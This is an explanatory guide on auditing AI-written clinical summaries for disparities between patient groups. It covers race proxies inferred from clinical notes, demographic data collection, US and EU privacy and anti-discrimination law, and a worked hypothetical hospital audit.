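The best model had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen white patient, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

Some of the predictive words named illnesses, such as sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure for Black patients. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, possibly because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. Other predictive words concerned family and religion. Among married women in Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients.

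Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from the same kind of notes, and the physicians were right only 54% of the time. The researchers conclude that people can't detect what the software detects. But the software would also have done no better than chance on these ten, because the researchers chose four notes that it had classified correctly, four that it had misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The physicians' own doubts are more persuasive, since they described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

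An AUC of 0.83 is poor for labelling patients, though impressive for notes without any mention of race. About 10% of the Boston patients were Black. If the model's scores followed a normal curve in each group, a cut-off that correctly labelled 60 of every 100 Black patients would also label about 123 of every 900 white patients as Black. About a third of the patients labelled Black would then be Black, compared with 5% of those labelled white, and a true gap of 10 points between Black and white patients would appear as about 3.

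Researchers in Toronto have used the same idea to address missing race fields. *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, the University Health Network's summary of the work, describes how they compared several language models with a neural network built to reflect how medical records group sentences into notes and notes into visits. This network predicted race more accurately and more evenly across groups. Adding fairness rules during training helped some models but made others less accurate. Many of the remaining differences were linked to how clinicians had written the notes.

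### When the same text determines the label and the score

That last finding is a problem for an audit of summaries, because the notes used to guess a patient's race are also the source text. Suppose that a hospital has equal numbers of Black and white patients. Complicated records belong to 60% of the Black patients and 40% of the white ones. Whatever the patient's race, the model omits an important fact from 40% of complicated records and 10% of simple ones. The true omission rates are

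Black patients: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

white patients: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

The gap is 6 points. If a classifier has learned that complicated records more often belong to Black patients, and it labels every complicated record as a Black patient's, the measured rates become 40% and 10%, a gap of 30 points.

In principle, using probabilities instead of labels can solve this. Chen and colleagues point out that a weighted estimate is unbiased if the outcome depends only on information the proxy also used. Since a summary depends on the source text, a proxy that used the whole text could meet this condition. In the example, a complicated record would count as 0.6 of a Black patient and a simple one as 0.4, which gives the correct rates of 28% and 22%.

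But the probabilities have to be right for the hospital being audited. If the classifier came from a hospital where 80% of complicated records and 20% of simple ones belonged to Black patients, the weighted gap would be 18 points, three times the true gap. The score also has to depend only on the text. If the auditor checks summaries against recordings of the visits, omissions will include things the clinician never wrote down, and those may be more common for one group even when the notes look alike.

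The classifier may also misclassify the patients who matter most to the audit. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, an essay by one of the Toronto researchers, reports that errors often remained where documentation was thin, and that some models drifted towards predicting the majority group. If a clinic writes less about its minority patients, a classifier like this might count many of them as white, and their poor summaries would lower the average summary quality for white patients.

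The overlap is smaller when the text has a narrow purpose. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) found that the features of pathology reports that identified the site of a cancer had little in common with those that predicted race. Removing the shared features changed accuracy for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points. A summary of a hospital stay, however, has to cover illnesses, family circumstances and skin findings, the same details that revealed race in the nursing notes.

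### Privacy and identity

Some patients have no recorded race because they declined to give it. Kallus and colleagues mention fear of discrimination as one reason. Estimating their race with a proxy overrides that choice, usually without their knowledge. It also adds sensitive information to records that a hospital may have stripped of names to protect these patients.

A guess can also be insulting because of the words it is based on. In one test by Adam and colleagues, adding a sentence that began "Loving and caring" to a note about a patient's mother changed the prediction from Black to white. "Difficult" and "demanding" were among the words that pointed to Black patients. A patient could therefore be labeled Black partly because a nurse found her demanding, and if the label entered her record, the next clinician or model might treat it as fact.

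The Toronto essay takes these objections seriously and warns that inferring race may reinforce categories that medicine has misused. But it argues that ignoring race also does harm, because nobody has to address disparities that nobody measures. This is a good argument for estimating a gap across thousands of patients, but it doesn't justify labelling individual patients. A weighted estimate requires no labels, and the hospital can delete the probabilities after the audit. The argument is also weaker where the hospital could ask patients directly, since researchers judge every proxy against self-report.

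### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy can help detect a gap if the hospital has names and addresses for everyone and self-reported race for a representative sample. The auditor can use the sample to measure the proxy's labelling errors and check whether summaries for mislabelled patients differ from those for correctly labelled ones. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also use such a sample to improve the proxy itself, using the outcome as an additional predictor. Their estimate of the gap is unbiased if the improved probabilities are correct on average for each outcome.

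Even then, the audit needs more summaries if label errors shrink the measured gap. Detecting a gap of 7 points instead of 10 takes about 800 summaries per group instead of 390. Xin and colleagues recommend treating proxy-based tests as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. A hospital that finds a large gap this way has reason to investigate, starting with whether the gap persists among patients from the same clinic with records of similar length.

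A small measured gap is harder to interpret, because errors in the proxy may have shrunk a larger one. If label errors shrink every gap to 70% of its true size, an auditor who counts groups as equivalent when the true gap is below 5 points would have to show that the measured gap is below 3.5. If the errors are related to summary quality, there is no such simple correction.

Without a sample of self-reported data, the auditor should report the range of possible gaps. A range of +10 to +30 points would justify action, but a range of −40 to +80 would mean the hospital needs better data. Reporting only a single estimate from the middle of the wider range would hide that uncertainty.

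Some uses of these estimates are indefensible. A hospital should not use race guessed from notes to declare its summaries fair unless it has checked the estimated probabilities against the race its own patients reported. It should not write a guess into anyone's record. It should also avoid using proxies to identify groups that the proxies rarely label correctly. In the data that Xin and colleagues used, only 20% of the people whom the software labelled "Others" (everyone outside the four largest groups) belonged in that category.

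## Collecting and linking demographic data for an audit

To avoid relying on proxies, a hospital has to ask patients for their demographic information or find out whether someone already has. It then has to link the answers to the summaries while protecting patients' privacy and complying with the law.

### The fields to store

Each row of an audit dataset describes one summary.

| Field | What to store | What it is for |
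|---|---|---|
| Source text | The exact record or transcript the model received, plus the recording for a scribe | Checking the summary for omissions and fabrications |
| Model and prompt version | Supplier, model, version number, prompt and settings | Tying a gap to the software that produced it |
| Draft and final summary | The model's text and the version the clinician signed | Separating the model's errors from those that reach the next reader |
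| Quality scores | Each error, its severity, and who or what found it | Recalculating the results and spotting strict raters |
| Demographic fields | The patient's own answers on age, sex, gender, ethnicity, language and disability, and who entered them | Comparing groups |
| Case mix | Diagnoses, record length, type of visit, interpreter use | Comparing similar records |
| Site and date | Clinic or ward, and date of the visit | Detecting differences between clinics and changes over time |
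| Patient code and sampling weight | A random code, and the number of patients each row represents | Grouping summaries of the same patient and correcting for oversampling |

An audit may find different disparities in the drafts than in the final summaries. Suppose that 40% of drafts omit an important fact, for English and Cantonese speakers alike. Clinicians then correct half of the faulty drafts for English speakers but only 30% of those for Cantonese speakers, perhaps because the clinicians understood less of the visit. The final omission rates are 20% and 28%, an 8-point gap that was absent from the drafts.

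The demographic fields belong in a separate file, joined to the text by the patient code. If staff typed the answers into the record, the summarising model would read them, and the audit could introduce a bias it was meant to measure. Separate files also make it easier to hide the patient's group from the raters, although the text may still mention it.

An audit also has to be repeatable. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue for audits of scribes that resemble post-marketing surveillance, in which regulators and drug companies keep tracking harms after a drug goes on sale. A University of Edinburgh review, summarised by epocrates, recommends checking accuracy across patient subgroups and monitoring after deployment. Only 13 of the 27 articles it covered were empirical studies, so the case for such audits rests more on plausible risks than on measured ones.

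### Who filled in the form

Some patients give their demographic details on a form or to a receptionist. In other cases, a receptionist may guess them from the patient's face, accent or surname, or copy them from an old referral letter. The database entries may look the same, so the auditor should ask the registration staff how they get these details.

Self-report is the usual standard for ethnicity because ethnicity partly depends on how people see themselves. Self-reported data can still contain errors, since a relative may answer for an unconscious patient, and the same person may choose differently when a form offers different options.

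A high rate of agreement between staff entries and patients' own answers can hide a serious problem. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 patients directly, and 920 describe themselves as white and 80 as Hispanic. Staff had recorded 910 of the white patients correctly and 10 as Hispanic, but they had recorded 40 of the Hispanic patients as white. Then

overall agreement = (910 + 40) / 1,000 = 95%

agreement for Hispanic patients = 40 / 80 = 50%

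Cohen's kappa between the labels and patients' actual ethnicity is only 0.59. Of the 50 patients labelled Hispanic, 80% are Hispanic, as are 4% of the 950 labelled white. If the labelling errors were unrelated to summary quality, a true gap of 10 points in omission rates would appear as about 7.6 points. But staff probably notice that a patient is Hispanic more often when she has a strong accent or needs an interpreter. The labelled group would then contain more of the harder consultations, and the gap could look larger than it is. A hospital can measure its own error rates by asking a random sample of patients from each recorded group to state their ethnicity.

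Missing entries cause a similar problem. Few patients in MIMIC-IV lack a recorded race, but race was missing for most cases in Anterior's audit of insurance software. It also matters whose entries are missing. For example, staff might fail to record the language of 20% of Cantonese speakers and 5% of English speakers, mostly people who arrived too ill to answer, and 60% of these patients' summaries might have an omission.

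| | Omission rate, language recorded | Share with no language recorded | True omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese speakers | 40% | 20% | 44% |
| English speakers | 30% | 5% | 31.5% |

An audit that dropped the incomplete records would find a gap of 10 points instead of 12.5. The hospital can ask patients again for the missing information before they go home. It can also score the summaries of patients it never reaches and report them as a separate group.

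Sex and gender need separate fields, because sex can affect which illnesses are relevant, while gender determines which pronouns the summary should use. If there is only one field, often copied from an insurance card, an auditor can't tell whether a summary that calls a transgender woman "he" repeats the hospital's error or adds a new one.

### Categories and small groups

American federal agencies are moving to a new standard for race and ethnicity data. The Office of Management and Budget (2024) replaced its 1997 standard in March 2024. Under the old standard, forms usually asked about Hispanic ethnicity and race separately. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) explains that the new standard combines them in one question and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category. According to the Data Foundation, an American nonprofit, the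 new standard has seven minimum categories, and an agency must let people write in something more specific unless it requests an exemption.

The standard governs federal data, but hospitals that report to federal agencies will probably have to adapt to it. Its future is uncertain. In March, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans. Agencies have until September 2029 to convert their data collections, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the administration was reviewing the standard. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that the Census Bureau has dropped its own plan for better data on race and ethnicity.

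If a hospital stores a patient's detailed answer as well as the category, it can reclassify the patient when the standard changes. A patient who writes "Lebanese" counts as white under the 1997 standard and as Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 one. If the hospital stored only "white", nobody could convert the entry later.

In England, the NHS has long used 16 ethnic categories from the 2001 census, plus a code for "not stated", while the 2021 census had 19. Chinese patients fall under "other ethnic groups" in the older codes and under "Asian" in the 2021 census. Two hospitals that report results for Asian patients may therefore differ in whether they include Chinese patients.

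Small groups tempt auditors to merge categories, which can hide the gap they are looking for. Suppose an audit includes 1,000 Asian patients. The omission rate is 55% for the 150 who are Chinese and 40% for the other 850, the same as for white patients. For the merged group it is

(150 × 55% + 850 × 40%) / 1,000 = 42%

Merging the groups has turned a 15-point gap for Chinese patients into a 2-point gap for Asian patients. It's better to publish the small group's result with its wide confidence interval, and to merge groups only when there is a reason to expect similar results. Even the finer categories would not identify Cantonese speakers, so language needs its own field.

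### What American privacy law removes

HIPAA protects identifiable health information in any form, so it covers the source text, the recording and the summary. But it lets a hospital use identifiable records to assess the quality of its own care, so an audit that stays inside the hospital doesn't have to remove names or dates.

To share records freely, the hospital has to de-identify them. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* lists the identifiers that the Safe Harbor method removes, and race and sex are not among them.

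| Information | Under Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity, sex, preferred language | May stay |
| Age | May stay up to 89; older patients go into one group, "90 or older" |
| Date of visit | Only the year may stay |
| Address | The state may stay, and the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in that area |
| Voice prints | Must go |
| Medical record number | Must go, but a code unrelated to the patient may replace it |

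An American hospital that strips race from its published notes is therefore removing more than Safe Harbor's list requires. It may have a good reason, because Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital not know of any way to identify a patient from the remaining information. For example, a rare language combined with a rare disease could be enough to identify someone.

If the auditor follows the rule on dates and keeps only the year, nobody can later work out which version of the model wrote a summary, so the auditor should record the version before deleting the date. Recordings are harder to share, since anyone with the audio could make a voice print from it.

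Instead of using Safe Harbor, a hospital can have a qualified expert determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. This could allow the hospital to keep exact dates. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small" because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can look up.

### Whether American discrimination law covers summaries

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI. It defines them as tools of any kind "used by a covered entity to support clinical decision-making".

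That definition doesn't mention summaries, so whether a summary fits it depends largely on how clinicians use the summary. A chart summary that a doctor reads before deciding whether to restart apixaban fits well. A scribe's note is also a record and a basis for billing, but it fits once another clinician relies on it. A plain-language letter to the patient fits less well.

Two official texts give some support for counting summaries as decision support, but neither is conclusive. A footnote in the 2024 regulation lists documentation forms and presentations of relevant data among decision-support interventions, but it explains a term from another regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) mentions "focused patient data reports and summaries" as a type of decision support, but the FDA regulates medical devices and applies a different law.

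*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, describes two sets of duties for covered tools. The ban on discrimination took effect in July 2024, and since May 2025 hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or the other listed characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A summarising model has no separate field for race, but it reads the patient's race wherever the source text mentions it. The letter doesn't explain whether that counts as an input.

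The letter suggests checking whether a tool's output varies with these characteristics. For a summariser, this would be a counterfactual test. The letter also lists auditing the tool in real use as one way to reduce risk. Neither is compulsory, and the office expects more from a large hospital than from a small practice.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The court left the provision on decision support tools in place, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register confirmed that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

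### The European permission to test for bias

European data protection law treats ethnicity and health as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on specific legal grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, but clinical text is health data, so even an audit by sex needs one of these grounds.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened one of these grounds in July 2026. The AI Act already let suppliers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to suppliers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, such as hospitals. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article especially emphasises systems whose outputs influence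 later inputs. A clinical summary fits this description when it enters the record and becomes source text for the next model.

Several conditions apply:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job. A hospital that only wanted a gender-swap test might fail this condition, because invented records could be good enough. A comparison of real patients should find it easier to meet.
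- The hospital must limit re-use, secure the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and document who has access.
- No other party may receive the data or have access to it.
- The hospital must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- Its records must explain why the processing was necessary.

Article 4a permits hospitals to test for bias but doesn't require them to. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to set clear limits on this permission and allow only what is strictly necessary.

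Summarising tools fall within the permission. The definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers software that infers from its input how to generate content, and the law firm CMS (2026) gives summarising data with Microsoft Copilot as an example. It is harder to say whether a particular summariser is high-risk. Under the amended Act, software used solely for convenience or for user assistance unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health is. A supplier might describe its scribe as a convenience, but a doctor who has seen one omit the word "not" from a summary might disagree. The hospital has the permission either way, so the answer mainly affects the supplier's duties.

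The Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used only for scientific research. A university that tests its own experimental summariser would therefore need another legal ground.

### Inside the hospital, or across several

| Route | What leaves the hospital | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The report | Staff can use names, exact dates and recordings | Small groups, and the hospital marks its own work |
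| Linkage through a trusted party | De-identified text, and demographic fields in a separate file | Outside researchers can do the scoring | More people handle sensitive data |
| Pooled results | Totals for each group | Larger numbers without sharing records | Every hospital has to score in the same way |
| Volunteers | Whatever the patients agree to | Self-reported fields and consent to keep audio | Volunteers may differ from other patients |

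An internal audit is the easiest kind to fit within American and European law. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) also recommends testing AI scribes locally, because a supplier's benchmarks may not reflect a hospital's own rooms, microphones and patients. An outside reviewer could check the method and the group totals without seeing any patient records.

Linkage through a trusted party, such as a university data centre, can keep the text and the demographic fields apart:

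1. The hospital gives each summary a random code and sends researchers the de-identified texts.
2. It sends the trusted party a table of codes and demographic fields, without any text.
3. The researchers score the summaries and send the codes and scores to the trusted party.
4. The trusted party joins the two tables and returns only the results for each group.

This arrangement has legal difficulties in both the United States and Europe. Under US law, sharing a code designed for re-identifying patients counts as disclosing protected health information. In Europe, Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the demographic data. The hospital can avoid sharing the demographic table by linking the scores to it in-house. European researchers may still need a legal ground for holding the texts, since removing names doesn't necessarily make a medical record anonymous.

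If several hospitals each calculate their own gap, they can combine the results without exchanging records:

pooled gap = Σ (gap_h / SE_h²) / Σ (1 / SE_h²)

SE of pooled gap = 1 / √[ Σ (1 / SE_h²) ]

Here gap_h is the gap at hospital h, and SE_h is its standard error. Suppose four hospitals each score 200 summaries for Cantonese speakers and 600 for English speakers, with omission rates near 50%. The standard error is about 4.1 points for each hospital's gap and 2.0 points for the pooled gap. A pooled gap of 5 points would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 9.

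This assumes that the true gap is the same everywhere. If it varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 points, the pooled standard error rises to 2.9 and the interval runs from about −1 to 11. Measuring this variation is useful because a hospital with a small gap may be doing something the others could copy.

Volunteers can give better information about themselves than any database, but they are not a random sample. Suppose that half of a hospital's Cantonese speakers have good English and an omission rate of 30%, while the other half have little English and a rate of 50%. If 60% of the first half volunteer but only 20% of the second, the rate among volunteers is

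(60 × 30% + 20 × 50%) / 80 = 35%

The true rate is 40%. Translated forms and an interpreter at recruitment would reduce this error. It arises easily, as in the Dutch scribe study that left some patients out of its interviews because of a language barrier.

### One hospital's audit from start to finish

A hypothetical American hospital used a language model to write discharge summaries for 20,500 patients last year. Of these, 18,000 prefer English, 2,000 Spanish and 500 Cantonese. Staff phoned the patients who had no recorded language, and these totals exclude another 300 they could not reach.

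The hospital writes down its plan before anyone sees a score. It will compare Spanish and Cantonese speakers with English speakers, count the summaries that omit an important fact, and treat a gap of less than 5 points as acceptable. Spanish-speaking and Cantonese-speaking patients help set that margin. The audit covers one version of the model and one summary per patient.

A random sample of 3,000 summaries would include only about 73 for Cantonese speakers. The hospital therefore uses all 500 summaries for that group, plus 1,000 for Spanish speakers and 1,500 for English speakers. Each rater gets a mix from all three groups, with the language field removed. At 11 minutes per summary, the rating takes 550 hours.

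| Preferred language | Summaries scored | Weight | With an omission | Gap from English (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 12 | 30% | |
| Spanish | 1,000 | 2 | 33% | 3 points (−0.7 to 6.7) |
| Cantonese | 500 | 1 | 42% | 12 points (7.1 to 16.9) |

For English speakers, the weight is 18,000 / 1,500 = 12. The auditor needs the weights to calculate the hospital's overall omission rate, because the sample contains far too many Cantonese speakers:

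(450 × 12 + 330 × 2 + 210 × 1) / 20,500 = 30.6%

Without the weights, the answer would be 990 / 3,000 = 33%.

The model clearly leaves more out of Cantonese speakers' summaries. The result for Spanish speakers is inconclusive, because the 90% interval used to test equivalence extends to 6.1 points, beyond the 5-point margin.

Next, the hospital checks case mix. Half of the Cantonese speakers' records are long, compared with 30% of the English speakers'. Among short records, the omission rates are 28% for Cantonese speakers and 21% for English speakers. Among long ones they are 56% and 51%. With the English speakers' mix of records, the adjusted gap is

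0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4 points

About half the gap therefore remains among records of similar length. Clinicians then read the faulty summaries to find what is missing. If most omissions concern symptoms that a relative reported, the hospital can send its supplier examples and ask doctors to check those passages in the meantime.

The published report gives the raw and adjusted gaps, the plan, the model version and the number of patients whose language is unknown. It calls the Spanish result inconclusive instead of describing the software as fair to Spanish speakers.

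### Objections to collecting the data

De-identified records can still reveal who a patient is. HHS describes the remaining risk as very small but "not zero", and it is greatest for patients who differ from everyone around them. If a table shows that one Somali speaker had a psychiatric admission, a neighbour may know who it was. A hospital can withhold small counts, but that hides the groups an audit is meant to protect. It could instead show the full results to an internal committee that includes patients, and publish only the results for larger groups.

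This conflict is sharper for recordings. Elsayed warns that voices and background sounds make people easier to identify, and recommends limiting how long hospitals keep raw audio where feasible, but an audit of a scribe needs that audio. Hospitals could balance privacy and auditing reasonably well by keeping recordings only for a sample of consenting patients and deleting them after scoring.

Someone could also use the data for another purpose, such as showing insurers which groups are expensive to treat. This objection is stronger in the United States, because HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer restricts health information once a hospital has de-identified it. The hospital can write limits on re-use and a deletion date into its contracts, much as Article 4a requires in Europe, but these contracts bind only those who sign them.

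Some patients won't want to answer demographic questions at all. The US health department acknowledged in the 2024 regulation that trust in health care providers differs between communities, particularly racially and ethnically diverse ones. A patient who fears immigration officials has a reason to leave a question about language or origin blank. Elsayed adds that hospitals often tell patients only that a recording helps with documentation, without explaining who else may use it.

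A hospital that asks patients for demographic data can explain why it is asking, who will see the answers and when it will delete the audit file. It should make clear that refusing won't affect a patient's care, and it should publish what it finds. These steps may persuade some patients, but anyone is still entitled to decline, and the audit should count those answers as missing.

### Documenting the dataset

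Later users of the data need to know how the hospital collected it. STANDING Together, an international project on health data for AI, has published 29 recommendations with input from more than 350 experts in 58 countries. Eighteen of the recommendations cover how to document datasets, according to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025). The project's earlier version, *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies*, begins with a recommendation to provide a plain-language summary that states where the data came from.

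For the invented hospital, that summary could state that the dataset contains 3,000 discharge summaries from one hospital and one year, all written by a language model, and that the sample deliberately includes every patient whose recorded language is Cantonese. The rest of the documentation should explain the sampling weights, who entered each demographic field, which categories the form offered, which groups the hospital merged, and how the 300 patients with unknown language differ from the others.
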